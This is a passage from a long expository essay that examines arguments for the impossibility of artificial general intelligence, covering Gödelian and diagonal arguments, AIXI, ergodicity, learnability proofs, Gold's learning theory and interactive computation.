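Penrose also concluded that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, tiny structures inside cells. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several critics saw little reason to accept this physics without the Gödelian argument. Penrose's theory requires new physics that no computer can simulate, so ordinary quantum computation wouldn't be enough.

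Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion in a 1951 lecture, that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems of a certain type that are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas thinks Gödel privately rejected the second possibility, but the theorem alone doesn't rule it out.

Even if the argument succeeded, it would concern the ability to recognise truths of arithmetic, not the ability to invent. Lucas comes close to the question of new functionality near the end of his paper, when he discusses Turing's suggestion that machines might change in kind once they become complex enough. Lucas allows that a very complicated machine might start doing intelligent things "which we had not programmed into it". But he says it would then no longer be a machine in the relevant sense. It would be a mind, which we might have built out of valves and relays. The claim that no machine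 can go beyond its programming therefore depends partly on what we call a machine, much as the strictest reading of Mappouras's rules makes AGI incomputable by definition.

### The diagonal construction

Gödel's proof uses much the same trick as the function g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1, which is computable but missing from the list f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Four programs are enough to see it at work:

| Program | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
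|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁: return the input | **1** | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| f₂: square the input | 1 | **4** | 9 | 16 |
| f₃: raise 2 to the power of the input | 2 | 4 | **8** | 16 |
| f₄: always return 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | **7** |

The diagonal values are 1, 4, 8, 7, and adding one to each gives 2, 5, 9, 8. These are the first four values of g, and none of the four programs produces them.

Ammon proves that no Turing machine generates all the functions that one of his "creative" machines could produce by applying this construction to any list, and he infers that no Turing machine can model such a machine. But a short ordinary program can carry out the construction by reading a program that generates a list and returning a program for g. It can produce a function missing from every list it receives because it receives the list as input. If we fix all its inputs in advance by some rule, its outputs also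 form a list, which has its own diagonal function.

Ammon concedes that his result has no bearing on which functions are effectively calculable. He also accepts that at each moment the machine's state and input completely determine its next step, so his example does not go beyond computation.

*Artificial, But Not Intelligent* (Keller, 2023) uses the same construction to argue against AGI. A learning algorithm turns a training set into a program. We can number all possible training sets and let fₙ be the program that the algorithm learns from the nth. Then g is a computable pattern that this algorithm won't learn from any data. Another algorithm might learn g but would miss some other computable pattern. Keller defines general intelligence as the ability to discover any computable regularity in any data, and concludes that no algorithm can have it.

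The proof assumes that every program the algorithm learns gives an answer for every input. Without that assumption, the algorithm could return any program in an ordinary programming language, including one for g. If that program is number m on the list, then computing g(m) means computing g(m) and then adding one, so the program never finishes on input m and there is no contradiction. The list contains every computable function, but some of its programs never finish on some inputs, and no algorithm can identify all of those programs.

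A learner therefore can't both be able to learn every computable function and guarantee that whatever it learns will work. Keller mentions in a footnote that programs may be faulty, and argues in the main text that any general intelligence must be prone to error. If such an intelligence may make errors, his diagonal proof no longer rules out algorithms.

A stronger result does allow for errors along the way. In 1967 Gold proved that no algorithm that sees a function's values one after another can eventually settle on a correct program for *every* computable function. But we have no evidence that people are free of this limit. Keller points out that people do mathematics and write software, for which no general algorithm exists. But both people and programs solve some mathematical problems and fail at others.

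Keller doesn't think AGI is impossible to build. He suggests that a physical process outside an algorithm's control could occasionally trigger the diagonal step, and that such a device might be quite simple. He also considers a conventional AI system and the programmers who keep modifying it to be generally intelligent when taken together. He rules out general intelligence only for an algorithm that runs without outside intervention.

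### The infinite choice barrier

Max Schlereth's "infinite choice barrier" (2025) combines several limits of this kind. Its central claim is that any computable method of making decisions does badly on some problems if the range of possible problems is open-ended enough. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, which applies to any property that depends only on what a program computes and that some programs have and others don't. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it has such a property. Giving nearly optimal answers is one such property, so no algorithm can decide which programs have it, and Schlereth concludes from this that no program has it.

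This doesn't follow. Rice's theorem also covers the property of adding one to every number. No algorithm can pick out all the programs that add one, but the three-line table still adds one to any binary number. Good programs may likewise exist even though we can't always recognise them by inspection.

Schlereth also argues that a system with a fixed set of symbols can't invent a concept that needs a symbol outside the set, so an AI trained only on Newton's physics, for example, could not arrive at the idea that time is relative. But Einstein introduced that idea in ordinary German, with mathematics that was already in use. A new concept needs a new arrangement of existing symbols, or at most a new word spelled with existing letters. The size of a program's alphabet therefore doesn't determine whether the program could find the right arrangement.

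### AIXI, the incomputable ideal

Keller and Schlereth both ask for a system that never misses anything, and no algorithm is perfect in that sense. The clearest example of a perfect but incomputable system is AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000.

AIXI takes actions one at a time, and receives an observation and a reward after each. It treats every possible program as a hypothesis about the world it is in:

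1. Give each program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2⁻ˡ, where l = ℓ, so that shorter programs count for more. If a 10-bit program and a 15-bit program both fit, the shorter one gets 2⁵ = 32 times the weight.
2. Discard the programs whose output conflicts with what has happened so far.
3. For each available course of action, average the total future reward over the remaining programs according to their weights.
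4. Take the first step of the course of action with the highest average, then repeat with the new observation.

No algorithm can carry this out, because the average covers all programs. Some of them run forever without producing the next observation, and no algorithm can identify every program that does.

In *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter worked out how incomputable AIXI is. A quantity is limit computable if some program keeps revising its guess and eventually settles on the right answer, as the program that withdraws its verdicts about stopping does. AIXI's choices aren't even limit computable. But for any margin ε, however small, there is a limit-computable agent whose expected reward is within ε of the best possible.

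Ties help explain why a small margin matters. If two actions are equally good, the estimates of their value can keep overtaking each other, so a program that always prefers the higher estimate may never settle on one. If it switches only when the other action looks better by at least a small margin, it eventually stops switching.

An agent of this sort would still be useless in practice, because it has to act at some point and nobody could tell when its guess had settled. Hutter also described a fully computable version, AIXI*tl*, that limits the length and running time of the programs it considers. Its computing time per step doubles with every extra bit of permitted program length, so it is too slow to be practical. A much cruder approximation ran on ordinary computers. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011), Joel Veness and colleagues, including Hutter, reported that, without being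 given the rules, it learned tic-tac-toe, a very simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only part of the maze.

These are small achievements, but they illustrate why an incomputable ideal doesn't make every general agent incomputable. In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction, but computable agents have scores too, and some score far higher than others. "AIXI is incomputable" implies "AGI is incomputable" only if we define AGI as achieving the maximum score, which no human reaches either.

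The ideal also depends on the choice of programming language, because program length varies between languages. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that a bad choice can make AIXI follow a certain routine forever, because it starts out assigning a very high probability to permanent disaster if it departs from that routine.

Keller's second argument, about data compression, has the same weakness. Finding a pattern in data lets us describe the data more briefly. A program that always found the shortest description would compute Kolmogorov complexity, which no algorithm can do, so every compression program misses some patterns. But compression programs are useful without being perfect, and people can't find the shortest description of every file either.

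### Uses that nobody can list in advance

Some arguments are more about the world an intelligent system has to act in than about the system itself. *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), by Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman, argues that general intelligence depends on finding and exploiting new affordances, which are opportunities or obstacles that an agent meets in pursuing its goals. An object's uses are typical affordances. A brick can be part of a wall, prop open a door, warm a bed or serve as a unit of weight, and people will find more uses for it as they acquire new purposes. The paper argues that nobody can list all these uses in advance, so an algorithm can't deal with them. It concludes that only organisms can exploit new affordances, and that the present algorithmic approach can't achieve AGI.

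It seems right that nobody could list all the uses of a brick. A robot that could choose only from its designers' list would be stuck whenever it needed a use that wasn't on it, so the argument is a good one against that design.

But an algorithm doesn't have to choose from such a list. Suppose a robot needs to keep a door open. It can look for anything within reach that is heavy enough, has enough grip and fits under the door, then try it. It can discover this way that a brick works, even if its program never mentions bricks. A program that lists all possible texts would list every use that anyone will ever describe, but nearly all of its output would be nonsense, so the difficulty is selecting the good ideas. A program can do some of that by testing ideas in the world, as people do.

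A defender could reply that the robot's designers chose which properties it considers. If a new use depends on, say, a magnetic field that the robot can't detect, no search will find it. That's true, but people can't detect magnetic fields unaided either, and they found uses for magnets by noticing what magnets did to other things. Roli and colleagues also hold that organisms maintain themselves and act for their own ends, a kind of agency that machines lack. This may be an important difference between organisms and present machines, but it doesn't follow from the fact that nobody can complete a list of uses.

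### Systems that nobody can model

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AGI would require mathematical models that nobody can obtain. They defend the argument in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They say human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings. Such a system keeps changing the conditions under which it operates, so its future is hard to predict from its past.

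They express this with the concept of ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin flip multiplies your wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average wealth across many players grows by 5% a round, since half of 1.5 plus half of 0.6 is 1.05. But one win and one loss multiply your wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. After a hundred rounds, players who began with $100 have more than $13,000 on average, while a typical player has about 50 cents.

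Landgrebe and Smith also argue that no training sample can be adequate for modelling human behaviour. Machine learning reduces a model's average error on a sample of past cases, which ensures good results on future cases only if they come from the same distribution. In their view, human behaviour and its surroundings are not ergodic and do not follow a fixed distribution.

A short program can simulate the gamble and work out that a player who stakes only a quarter of their wealth each round will typically gain about 0.6% a round instead of losing 5%. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that real complex systems lack the regularity of this simple example. The argument therefore depends on how irregular human life is, which ergodicity alone doesn't settle. Requiring a guarantee also sets a high standard, since people too learn from a past that differs from their future, and they often manage without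 one.

Landgrebe and Smith have good answers to some arguments *for* AGI. Enthusiasts sometimes cite universal approximation theorems, which show that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as we like. *Why machines will still not rule the world* points out that these theorems assume a fixed function and don't show that training will find the right network. Landgrebe and Smith also point out that simulating a brain as a physical system would require knowing the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with everything in the environment that affects them.

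On this last point, they say they "do not claim that a complex system's dynamics are uncomputable once known". They claim that nobody can obtain the equations, parameters and starting conditions, but that claim doesn't rule out a program that behaves as intelligently as a person.

They also question benchmark scores, because test questions leak into training data and some tests are faulty. OpenAI audited 138 problems from the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Leaked answers make scores too high, but some of these flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which makes scores too low. Neither problem shows that a machine can't have the ability being tested.

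### Rapaport's reply

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, distinguishes two meanings of "cannot" in Landgrebe and Smith's book. It might mean that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems, or that no such method can exist. Landgrebe and Smith claim the latter and compare it to Turing's proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it stops. Turing derived a contradiction from the assumption that such an algorithm exists. Rapaport finds no such derivation in the book, which instead surveys existing methods and cites eminent physicists who thought that a sufficiently radical advance would never come. He suggests that physicists before Newton might have said the same about calculus.

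His other main objection is that AGI doesn't need a perfect model. Landgrebe and Smith assume that engineers would have to emulate the human neurocognitive system, reproducing in detail how it works. Rapaport thinks it would be enough to produce similar results by another method. Because people vary, there is also no single standard brain to copy, and an artificial system would only need to fall within the human range.

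People don't have complete models of the world either. Rapaport cites the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued in 1985 that a model has to leave things out, because anyone who attended to every detail couldn't act. For self-driving cars, for example, Landgrebe and Smith ask for the sort of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Human drivers don't have it, and a self-driving car that caused fewer serious accidents than they do would be good enough.

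Landgrebe and Smith's best answer is probably that in a complex system the errors of an approximate model grow exponentially. Weather forecasts have this problem, so forecasters take new measurements and start again before the errors grow too large. A system that keeps observing its surroundings can do the same, for example by asking the other person in a conversation what they meant.

Rapaport shares some of Landgrebe and Smith's doubts about purely statistical learning, and would combine it with explicit reasoning and common-sense knowledge. He compares their argument to saying that we can't reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. The comparison is fair, but Rapaport doesn't show that anyone will succeed in building AGI.

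### Learning that would take too long

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that human-like behaviour is computable. They claim to prove that learning such behaviour from data is *intractable*, meaning that the time required grows too fast with the size of the problem for any realistic computer to handle.

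Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, sets out their proof and disputes it. The proof concerns a task called AI-by-Learning. A learner receives examples of situations and of what people do in them, drawn from a distribution D. It has to find a program A, no longer than K bits, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε.

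Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ contains the behaviours that are suitably human-like in s. The fraction is the chance that a random guess would be acceptable. The program only has to beat random guessing by a small amount ε, and the learner only has to succeed some of the time. This standard is very low, so it would be remarkable to prove that no practical method can meet it.

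The proof compares this task to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, we get examples of inputs with yes-or-no answers, and we are promised that either a short, efficient program gives the right answer every time or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. We have to say which is true. Computer scientists have shown that this is intractable under standard assumptions that nearly all of them accept but nobody has proved.

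Suppose we had a fast learner for AI-by-Learning. We could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance and test the resulting program on new examples. If the program did better than chance, a good short program must exist. If the learner kept failing, there would almost certainly be none. We could therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, but that problem is intractable, so no such learner exists.

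As Guerzhoy explains, the meaning of D mistakenly changes in the proof. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof the learner has to cope with whatever distribution Perfect-vs-Chance supplies. A learner might do well on human behaviour and fail on those artificial examples. Human behaviour is highly structured. A person playing chess, for instance, nearly always makes legal moves, which rules out most distributions. The proof shows that no fast learner can handle *every* distribution, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions are not learnable in this sense. The no-free-lunch theorems have a similar limitation.

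Guerzhoy illustrates the mistake by replacing AGI with the task of recognising the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that learning this task is intractable. But neural networks have done it well since 2012, partly because the networks used for images have suitable inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies to find some patterns more readily than others.

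Guerzhoy also considers whether someone could repair the proof by focusing on a small part of human behaviour. People can encrypt messages with a secret random key that they use only once, and no learner can predict the result without the key. This shows that some human behaviour is unlearnable, but other people can't predict it either, and nobody would call them unintelligent for that. A repaired proof would have to define human-like behaviour precisely and show that the unlearnable part matters. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that AGI is learnable.

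### How many of these arguments concern computability?

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts arguments about the limits of language models into five types, according to what they claim about human-level language:

- **No Turing machine can produce it.** Guerzhoy puts Lovelace's remark and the direct form of Penrose's argument here.
- **A Turing machine could produce it, but only in an impractical amount of time.** The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that a mind has to work out which of its beliefs an event leaves unchanged, which is intractable in general.
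- **A model can't learn it from a feasible amount of data.** This is the claim that van Rooij and colleagues tried to prove.
- **The model can't represent it, whatever its training.** Some critics liken language models to programs that predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words. Such programs can't add two numbers of arbitrary length.
- **It isn't a computational process at all.** Some indirect uses of Gödel's theorem amount to this.

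Many of these arguments are about learning, even when they sound like stronger claims about computability. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that a system needs an internal model of the world and that language models don't have one. Guerzhoy takes this to be a claim about what models can learn from text, since a large enough network could in principle represent a model of the world. Landgrebe and Smith's argument also seems to be about learning, since they accept that known dynamics would be computable but object that no adequate training sample exists.

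The result partly depends on how Guerzhoy reads the critics. When they say that a model lacks some mechanism, he treats this as a claim about learning unless they say otherwise. Some of them may have meant something else, but his rule is reasonable because it attributes to them a claim that could well be true. It also changes what would count as evidence, because people can test whether a particular system can learn something from particular data. A failure would tell us little about algorithms in general.

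Guerzhoy also argues against the claim that human-level language is intractable. Physical processes on Earth produced organisms that can talk. If producing such organisms is intractable, he argues, then either an extraordinarily unlikely event happened here, or P = NP, which would mean that many problems experts consider intractable are not. As stated, the argument omits a third possibility, because intractability describes how the computation required grows as problems get larger without limit. Evolution only had to produce brains of one size, on one planet, over a few billion years. It could have done that even if the general problem is intractable, and so could engineers.

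## Formal models of machines that learn from data and environments

In their 2025 theorem, Mappouras and Rossides compare what a program can do with what was in "the initial algorithm itself". The most obvious objection is that a learning program's abilities depend on its data as well as its text.

To state the objection exactly, let L be a learner, a fixed program that reads some data d and returns another program, L(d). The capability at issue is which output L(d) gives for each input. Changing either L or d may change this capability, so neither determines it alone. Together they do, provided L uses no randomness.

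A learner that ignores its data and always returns the same program is one extreme, since everything it will ever do is in its text. The universal machine is the other extreme. Cockshott and Michaelson (2007), in *Are there new models of computation?*, write its defining property as UTM(TMᵢ + Tⱼ) = TMᵢ(Tⱼ), where TMᵢ is the description of a machine and Tⱼ is the tape it works on. Seen as a learner, the universal machine takes the description as its data and behaves as the machine described, so its own text is the same whether it adds numbers or plays chess.

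This is a counterexample to the theorem, unless "present in the algorithm" means only that some input would produce the capability. Mappouras would call it training, though, because somebody wrote the description on the tape. Most learners lie between the extremes, and it takes more care to work out what came from the algorithm and what came from its input.

### A learner with eight possible inputs

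Suppose each input is three bits, from 000 to 111, and the output is one bit. A function assigns 0 or 1 to each of the eight inputs, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible functions.

The simplest learner stores labelled cases in a table and looks them up. Given all eight cases, it can compute any of the 256 functions, depending on the labels. Given only three, it has no basis for answering the other five, because 2⁵ = 32 functions fit the stored cases, and for each missing input half of them give 0 and half give 1.

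Another learner assumes that the answer is a parity function, which returns 1 if an odd number of the bits it uses are 1. There are eight such functions on three bits, since each bit is either used or not. The inputs 100, 010 and 001 each contain a single 1, so each label shows whether the function uses that bit. If the labels are 1, 0 and 1, the function uses the first and third bits, and the learner can work out the labels of the other five inputs.

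| Input | Label supplied | Storing learner | Parity learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 000 | none | no answer | 0 |
| 011 | none | no answer | 1 |
| 101 | none | no answer | 0 |
| 110 | none | no answer | 1 |
| 111 | none | no answer | 0 |

The choice of inputs matters. With 100, 010 and 110, the learner would find out nothing about the third bit, because the label of 110 follows from the other two. The learner can identify the rule from half of the 56 possible choices of three inputs.

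We can measure in bits how much the data and the learner's assumption each contribute. Singling out one function among 256 takes 8 bits of information. The storing learner gets all 8 from the data. The parity learner's assumption cuts the 256 functions to 8, supplying 5 bits, and the three labels supply the other 3. The assumption's share grows quickly with the number of input bits. For ten-bit inputs there are 2¹⁰²⁴ functions, and a parity learner needs ten cases to predict the other 1,014.

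But the assumption helps only if it is true. Suppose the real function is majority, which returns 1 when at least two of the three bits are 1. The labels of 100, 010 and 001 are then all 0, so the parity learner concludes that the answer is always 0. It gets four of the remaining five inputs wrong. Averaged over all 256 functions, its predictions for unseen inputs are right half the time, as expected from the no-free-lunch theorems. The parity learner's success therefore depends on where the labels come from, which its text doesn't determine.

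The storing learner's text is the same whichever of the 256 functions it will later compute. If all 256 were present at the start, then a function's presence doesn't show that a machine can compute it, because this one can't compute any of them with an empty table. If some were absent, the learner gains them when its table fills up, and the theorem is false. Mappouras and Rossides could call a filled table a permutation of existing capabilities only by using the strict definition of novelty again, which also excludes Euclid's method.

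### Learning without knowing when you have finished

Three cases are enough for the parity learner because it has only eight candidates. A learner with infinitely many candidates may never be able to confirm that it has the right one.

The trial-and-error procedures that Putnam and Gold studied in 1965 may change an answer any finite number of times, and only the last answer counts. *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* credits Gold's 1965 paper with the idea that a computation can converge in the limit without ever halting, and calls his 1967 paper the first mathematical theory of learning from examples.

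In Gold's 1967 paper, a language is any set of strings over a fixed alphabet. The learner knows which class the language belongs to but not which member of the class it is. It receives information one string at a time and guesses the language after each. It identifies the language in the limit if, from some point on, its guesses are all the same and all correct. Gold's abstract, reprinted in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, distinguishes two ways of presenting the information. A text lists every string of the language in any order. An informant goes through every possible string and labels each by whether it belongs to the language.

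The difference is easiest to see with a one-letter alphabet. Let language 1 contain only *a*, language 2 contain *a* and *aa*, and so on, so that language n contains every string of up to n letters. A learner can identify all of these from a text by guessing that the longest string so far is the longest there is. Now add one more language, which contains *every* string of *a*s. No learner can identify all the languages in this larger class from a text, and the proof is short:

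1. Repeat *a* until the learner guesses language 1. It must do so eventually, because *a*, *a*, *a*… is a text for language 1.
2. Then repeat *aa* until it guesses language 2, for the same reason.
3. Carry on in this way with longer and longer strings.
4. The complete sequence contains every string, so it is a text for the infinite language. But the learner has changed its guess infinitely often and never settles.

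With an informant, the learner can avoid this problem by guessing the infinite language until the informant rejects a string, and then guessing that the longest accepted string marks the limit. Gold also found that the context-sensitive languages, a very broad class, are learnable from an informant, while even the regular languages, which a machine with fixed memory can recognise, are not learnable from a text.

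What a learner can become able to do therefore depends partly on the kind of evidence it gets. The proof above doesn't assume that the learner is an algorithm, so it covers anything whose guesses depend only on the strings so far, including people. That is why Gold's theorem interested people who study how children learn to talk. Johnson (2004) sets out an argument that children who get no information about which sentences are wrong must have some innate ability that makes up for it. Many people see Gold's theorem as the precise version of this argument, though Johnson notes that views differ about what the theorem shows. If the argument is right, a child is somewhat like the parity learner, because part of what she can eventually do comes from assumptions that nobody taught her.

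Generating valid strings of a language is easier than identifying the language. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan require only that the learner produce valid strings that were not in its sample. They prove that this is possible for any list of candidate languages, even an infinite one, provided that each language is infinite and the learner can check whether a given string belongs to a given candidate. A learner can therefore eventually produce new, valid strings reliably without ever identifying the language.

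Burgin, in *The Rise and Fall of the Church-Turing Thesis*, thinks some of these machines can do more than a Turing machine. He regards the rule that an algorithm must stop when it gives its result as a prejudice, and calls machines that drop the rule "super-recursive". A trial-and-error procedure can eventually be right about whether each program stops, but each of its steps is ordinary computation. The extra power comes from counting a verdict as computed even though nobody can tell that it is final. At any time, at least one of the procedure's current verdicts is wrong, so this isn't a capability in the sense of a mapping that a system can carry out reliably.

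Burgin accepts that some problems remain undecidable even for these machines. He uses this to argue against the "puzzle principle" from a 1986 book on artificial intelligence, which holds that a computer can solve any problem by trial and error if we have a way to recognise a solution. This objection seems unfair. Nobody has a mechanical way to recognise a program that solves the halting problem, so the principle does not cover that case. If a program can check candidates, and some candidate with a finite description is correct, trying them all in order will find it, though the search may take longer than a human lifetime.

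### Wegner's claim that interaction exceeds algorithms

Gold's learner receives a stream of strings but has no influence on it. Most real computers do influence their input. For example, a robot's camera images change after it pushes a cup. In the 1997 article "Why Interaction Is More Powerful than Algorithms", the computer scientist Peter Wegner argued that Turing machines can't capture this kind of computing.

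*Paraconsistency of Interactive Computation* contrasts algorithmic computation, which turns a finite input that is complete at the start into a finite output at the end, with interactive computation, in which output can affect later input. In *Beyond Turing Machines*, Ammon (2009) reports Wegner's mathematical reason for thinking that this matters. An interacting machine faces endless streams of input, and no numbered list can include all such streams. In a 2004 paper with Eugene Eberbach, Wegner named the Internet, evolution and robotics as things that Turing machines are too weak to describe.

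Dina Goldin supplied the standard model, the persistent Turing machine. *Reactive Turing Machines* (2011) describes it as having a read-only input tape, a write-only output tape, and a read-write work tape. In each "macrostep", the machine reads a new input, computes until it halts, and leaves an output. The work tape keeps its contents from one macrostep to the next.

The parity learner makes a good persistent machine. In the table, each row is one macrostep.

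| Work tape before | Input | Output | Work tape after |
|---|---|---|---|
| blank | What is 110? | unknown | blank |
| blank | 100 gives 1 | noted | 100 gives 1 |
| 100 gives 1 | 010 gives 0 | noted | 100 gives 1, 010 gives 0 |
| 100 gives 1, 010 gives 0 | What is 110? | 1 | no change |

The machine gives two different answers to the same question because its output is a computable function of the whole history of inputs, not of the question alone. This changes the notion of what a machine computes. *Computation Environments, An Interactive Semantics for Turing Machines* (2012) likewise describes persistent machines as extending computing to "computable nonfunctions over histories" and not to incomputable functions over strings.

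This change is useful for studying new functionality because it lets us compare a machine with an earlier version of itself, a comparison that is absent from the circuit proof.

Cockshott and Michaelson deny that the change adds any power. They imagine a computer that people teach through a teletype, a typewriter-like terminal that can also punch every keystroke onto paper tape. If we feed the tape from the computer's whole working life to an identical computer with the same starting program, the second computer goes through the same states and gives the same outputs. They also show how to turn an ordinary three-tape Turing machine into a persistent one by replacing every instruction to halt with an instruction to return to the starting state. The resulting machine never stops, but it is still a Turing machine.

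Wegner's supporters could answer that nobody could have punched the paper tape before the interaction, because what people typed depended on the computer's replies. That's a fair description of how such systems work, but it doesn't give the computer any new power. If a program could simulate the people at the keyboard, one Turing machine could run both sides of the conversation without a tape. Otherwise, the tape contains something incomputable that came from the people.

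Cockshott and Michaelson concede that input can increase how much information a computer stores, which follows from the complexity limit on closed programs. A computer with a 64-kilobyte start-up chip and no input can never put much more than 64 kilobytes of information on its disk, however large the disk is, but it could if it had a keyboard or a network connection. They allow that the distinction "has some practical validity" so far as this is what Wegner and Eberbach had in mind.

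This concession matters more for the 2025 theorem than the dispute about computability does, because a machine can gain a capability from computable input as long as the input contains something the machine lacked.

### Where incomputable power could enter

Other models do go beyond Turing machines, and in each case one can find the place where the extra power gets in.

In 2001, Jan van Leeuwen and Jiří Wiedermann began publishing on machines that evolve while they interact, and *Modelling interactive computing systems* counts their work among the main theories of interaction. They had in mind systems like the Internet, where people keep replacing hardware and software without switching the whole system off. A description written at the start does not cover these later changes. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann represent them as *advice*, a piece of text that becomes available to the machine at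 time t. The text may depend on t but not on the machine's input, and it need not follow any computable rule.

A small amount of advice can let a machine solve a problem that no algorithm can solve. Suppose that at time 1,000 the machine receives a ten-bit number giving how many of the first 1,000 programs eventually stop. It runs all 1,000 programs side by side until that many have stopped, and the others never will. With a suitable number for every time t, the machine can settle the halting question for every program. Each step is mechanical, but no algorithm could have supplied all the numbers.

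Evolving machines can do incomputable things if their upgrades are incomputable, but it is hard to see how anyone could show that real upgrades are. Over any finite period, engineers install only a finite string of updates, which an ordinary program could contain from the start. The model is right that nobody in 1990 could have written such a program for the Internet, but the obstacle was what people knew then, not what is computable.

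Ammon also argues that a system can escape every description given in advance by changing its own description as it interacts. He says such systems compute incomputable functions, in the sense of "determining values of functions for given arguments". This is a weak sense of computing, because any finite number of an incomputable function's values fits in a table, and a storing learner could give them all correctly if somebody told it what they were.

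Wegner, Eberbach and Burgin make the boldest claim, that interaction machines can accept arbitrary languages, though they don't claim that these machines are a complete model of computation. There are more languages than programs, so no finite program can account for this ability, and the environment has to supply what the program lacks. The environment then serves as what Turing in 1939 called an oracle, an "unspecified means of solving number-theoretic problems", which he said could not be a machine.

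*Superrecursive Features of Interactive Computation* (2007) lists oracle machines and inductive Turing machines among the devices stronger than Turing machines. An oracle supplies incomputable input, while an inductive machine changes what counts as a result, since it can give one without halting. Interaction alone provides neither. Michael Prasse and Peter Rittgen came to the same conclusion in a 1998 reply to Wegner, which Ammon quotes, writing that Wegner's machines "cannot compute non-recursive functions", meaning functions that no Turing machine computes.

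None of this supports the argument that AGI is incomputable. If people needed incomputable input to invent things, a machine in the same surroundings could receive that input too.

### Random input and natural selection

The data need not come from a teacher who knows the function. If someone tosses a coin eight times and writes the results into the storing learner's table, the learner then computes one of the 256 functions, each with equal probability. That function was not in the program.

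Random variation is cheap but useless without some way to keep the good results. Suppose the surroundings reward one particular function, and all the machine ever finds out is its score, the number of inputs out of eight that it currently gets right. There are several ways to proceed:

- Fill in the whole table at random again and again until the score is eight. This takes 256 attempts on average.
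- Start with a random table, flip one randomly chosen entry at a time, and keep the change if the score goes up. This takes about 16 flips on average.
- Go through the eight entries in order, flipping each one and undoing the flip if the score drops. This takes eight flips.

The last method is the fastest and uses no random choices, so the new ability did not come from the coin tosses. They only provided candidates, and the scores provided the information about which function was worth having. Random search makes more sense when there is too little information about the problem to search systematically, which is roughly the situation in natural selection.

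Living things do gain abilities this way. In Richard Lenski's long-running experiment with the bacterium *E. coli*, one of twelve populations gained the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen after about 31,500 generations. The bacteria already had a gene for taking in citrate, but it was inactive when oxygen was present. A copying error put a second copy of the gene beside a genetic switch that works in oxygen. This accidental mutation combined existing parts, and it was useful because the flask contained citrate.

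Eberbach has argued that evolution isn't algorithmic. According to Cockshott and Michaelson, one of his reasons is that the standard of fitness itself evolves, so the process has no fixed end. They see nothing unusual in this, because a universal machine can run a program that rewrites itself, including its stopping condition. They also point out that Eberbach himself says every evolutionary algorithm can run on a Turing machine, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that evolutionary algorithms are more than algorithms.

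Eberbach also claims that an evolving Turing machine could solve the halting problem if the fitness standard reached its optimum for programs that halt. Cockshott and Michaelson reply that nobody could construct an effective test for such fitness. The test would again be an oracle, which the machine would consult through selection.

Organisms live in a physical world that may not be computable, so evolution may not be just a program. But the way selection creates new functions doesn't depend on whether the world is computable, as the eight-entry table shows.

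### Data without a teacher

Mappouras has an answer to much of this, because he counts training data as a kind of teacher. On his view, a learner that gains an ability from data has received it from a system that already had it.

This is a good answer for some data. Whoever labelled all eight cases for the storing learner knew the whole function, and the learner only copied it. Text written by people also contains many human skills, so when a trained language model can do something, it is reasonable to ask first whether somebody wrote down how to do it.

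The answer should fail for raw measurements of nature, because there the source of the data doesn't know anything. Consider a program that works as follows:

1. Read a list of pairs of numbers, x and y.
2. Assume that y = c × xᵏ for some constants c and k.
3. Take logarithms, which turns this relation into a straight line, and find the line that fits the data best.
4. Return a program that calculates c × xᵏ for any x.

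Let x be a planet's average distance from the Sun and y the time it takes to orbit, both measured with the Earth's as 1. For the six planets Johannes Kepler knew, the pairs run from 0.387 and 0.241 for Mercury to 9.54 and 29.5 for Saturn. The program finds that c is 1 and k is 1.5 in y = cxᵏ, which gives Kepler's third law. It returns a program that outputs 84 when given a distance of 19.2. Uranus is at that distance and takes 84 years, but nobody knew it was a planet until 1781.

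No teacher gave the program this ability, since the astronomers who measured the planets' positions before Kepler didn't know the law. The program didn't contain the law any more than it contained other relations. If x is the time a stone has been falling, in seconds, and y is the distance it has fallen, in metres, the same program finds that k is 2 and c is about 4.9.

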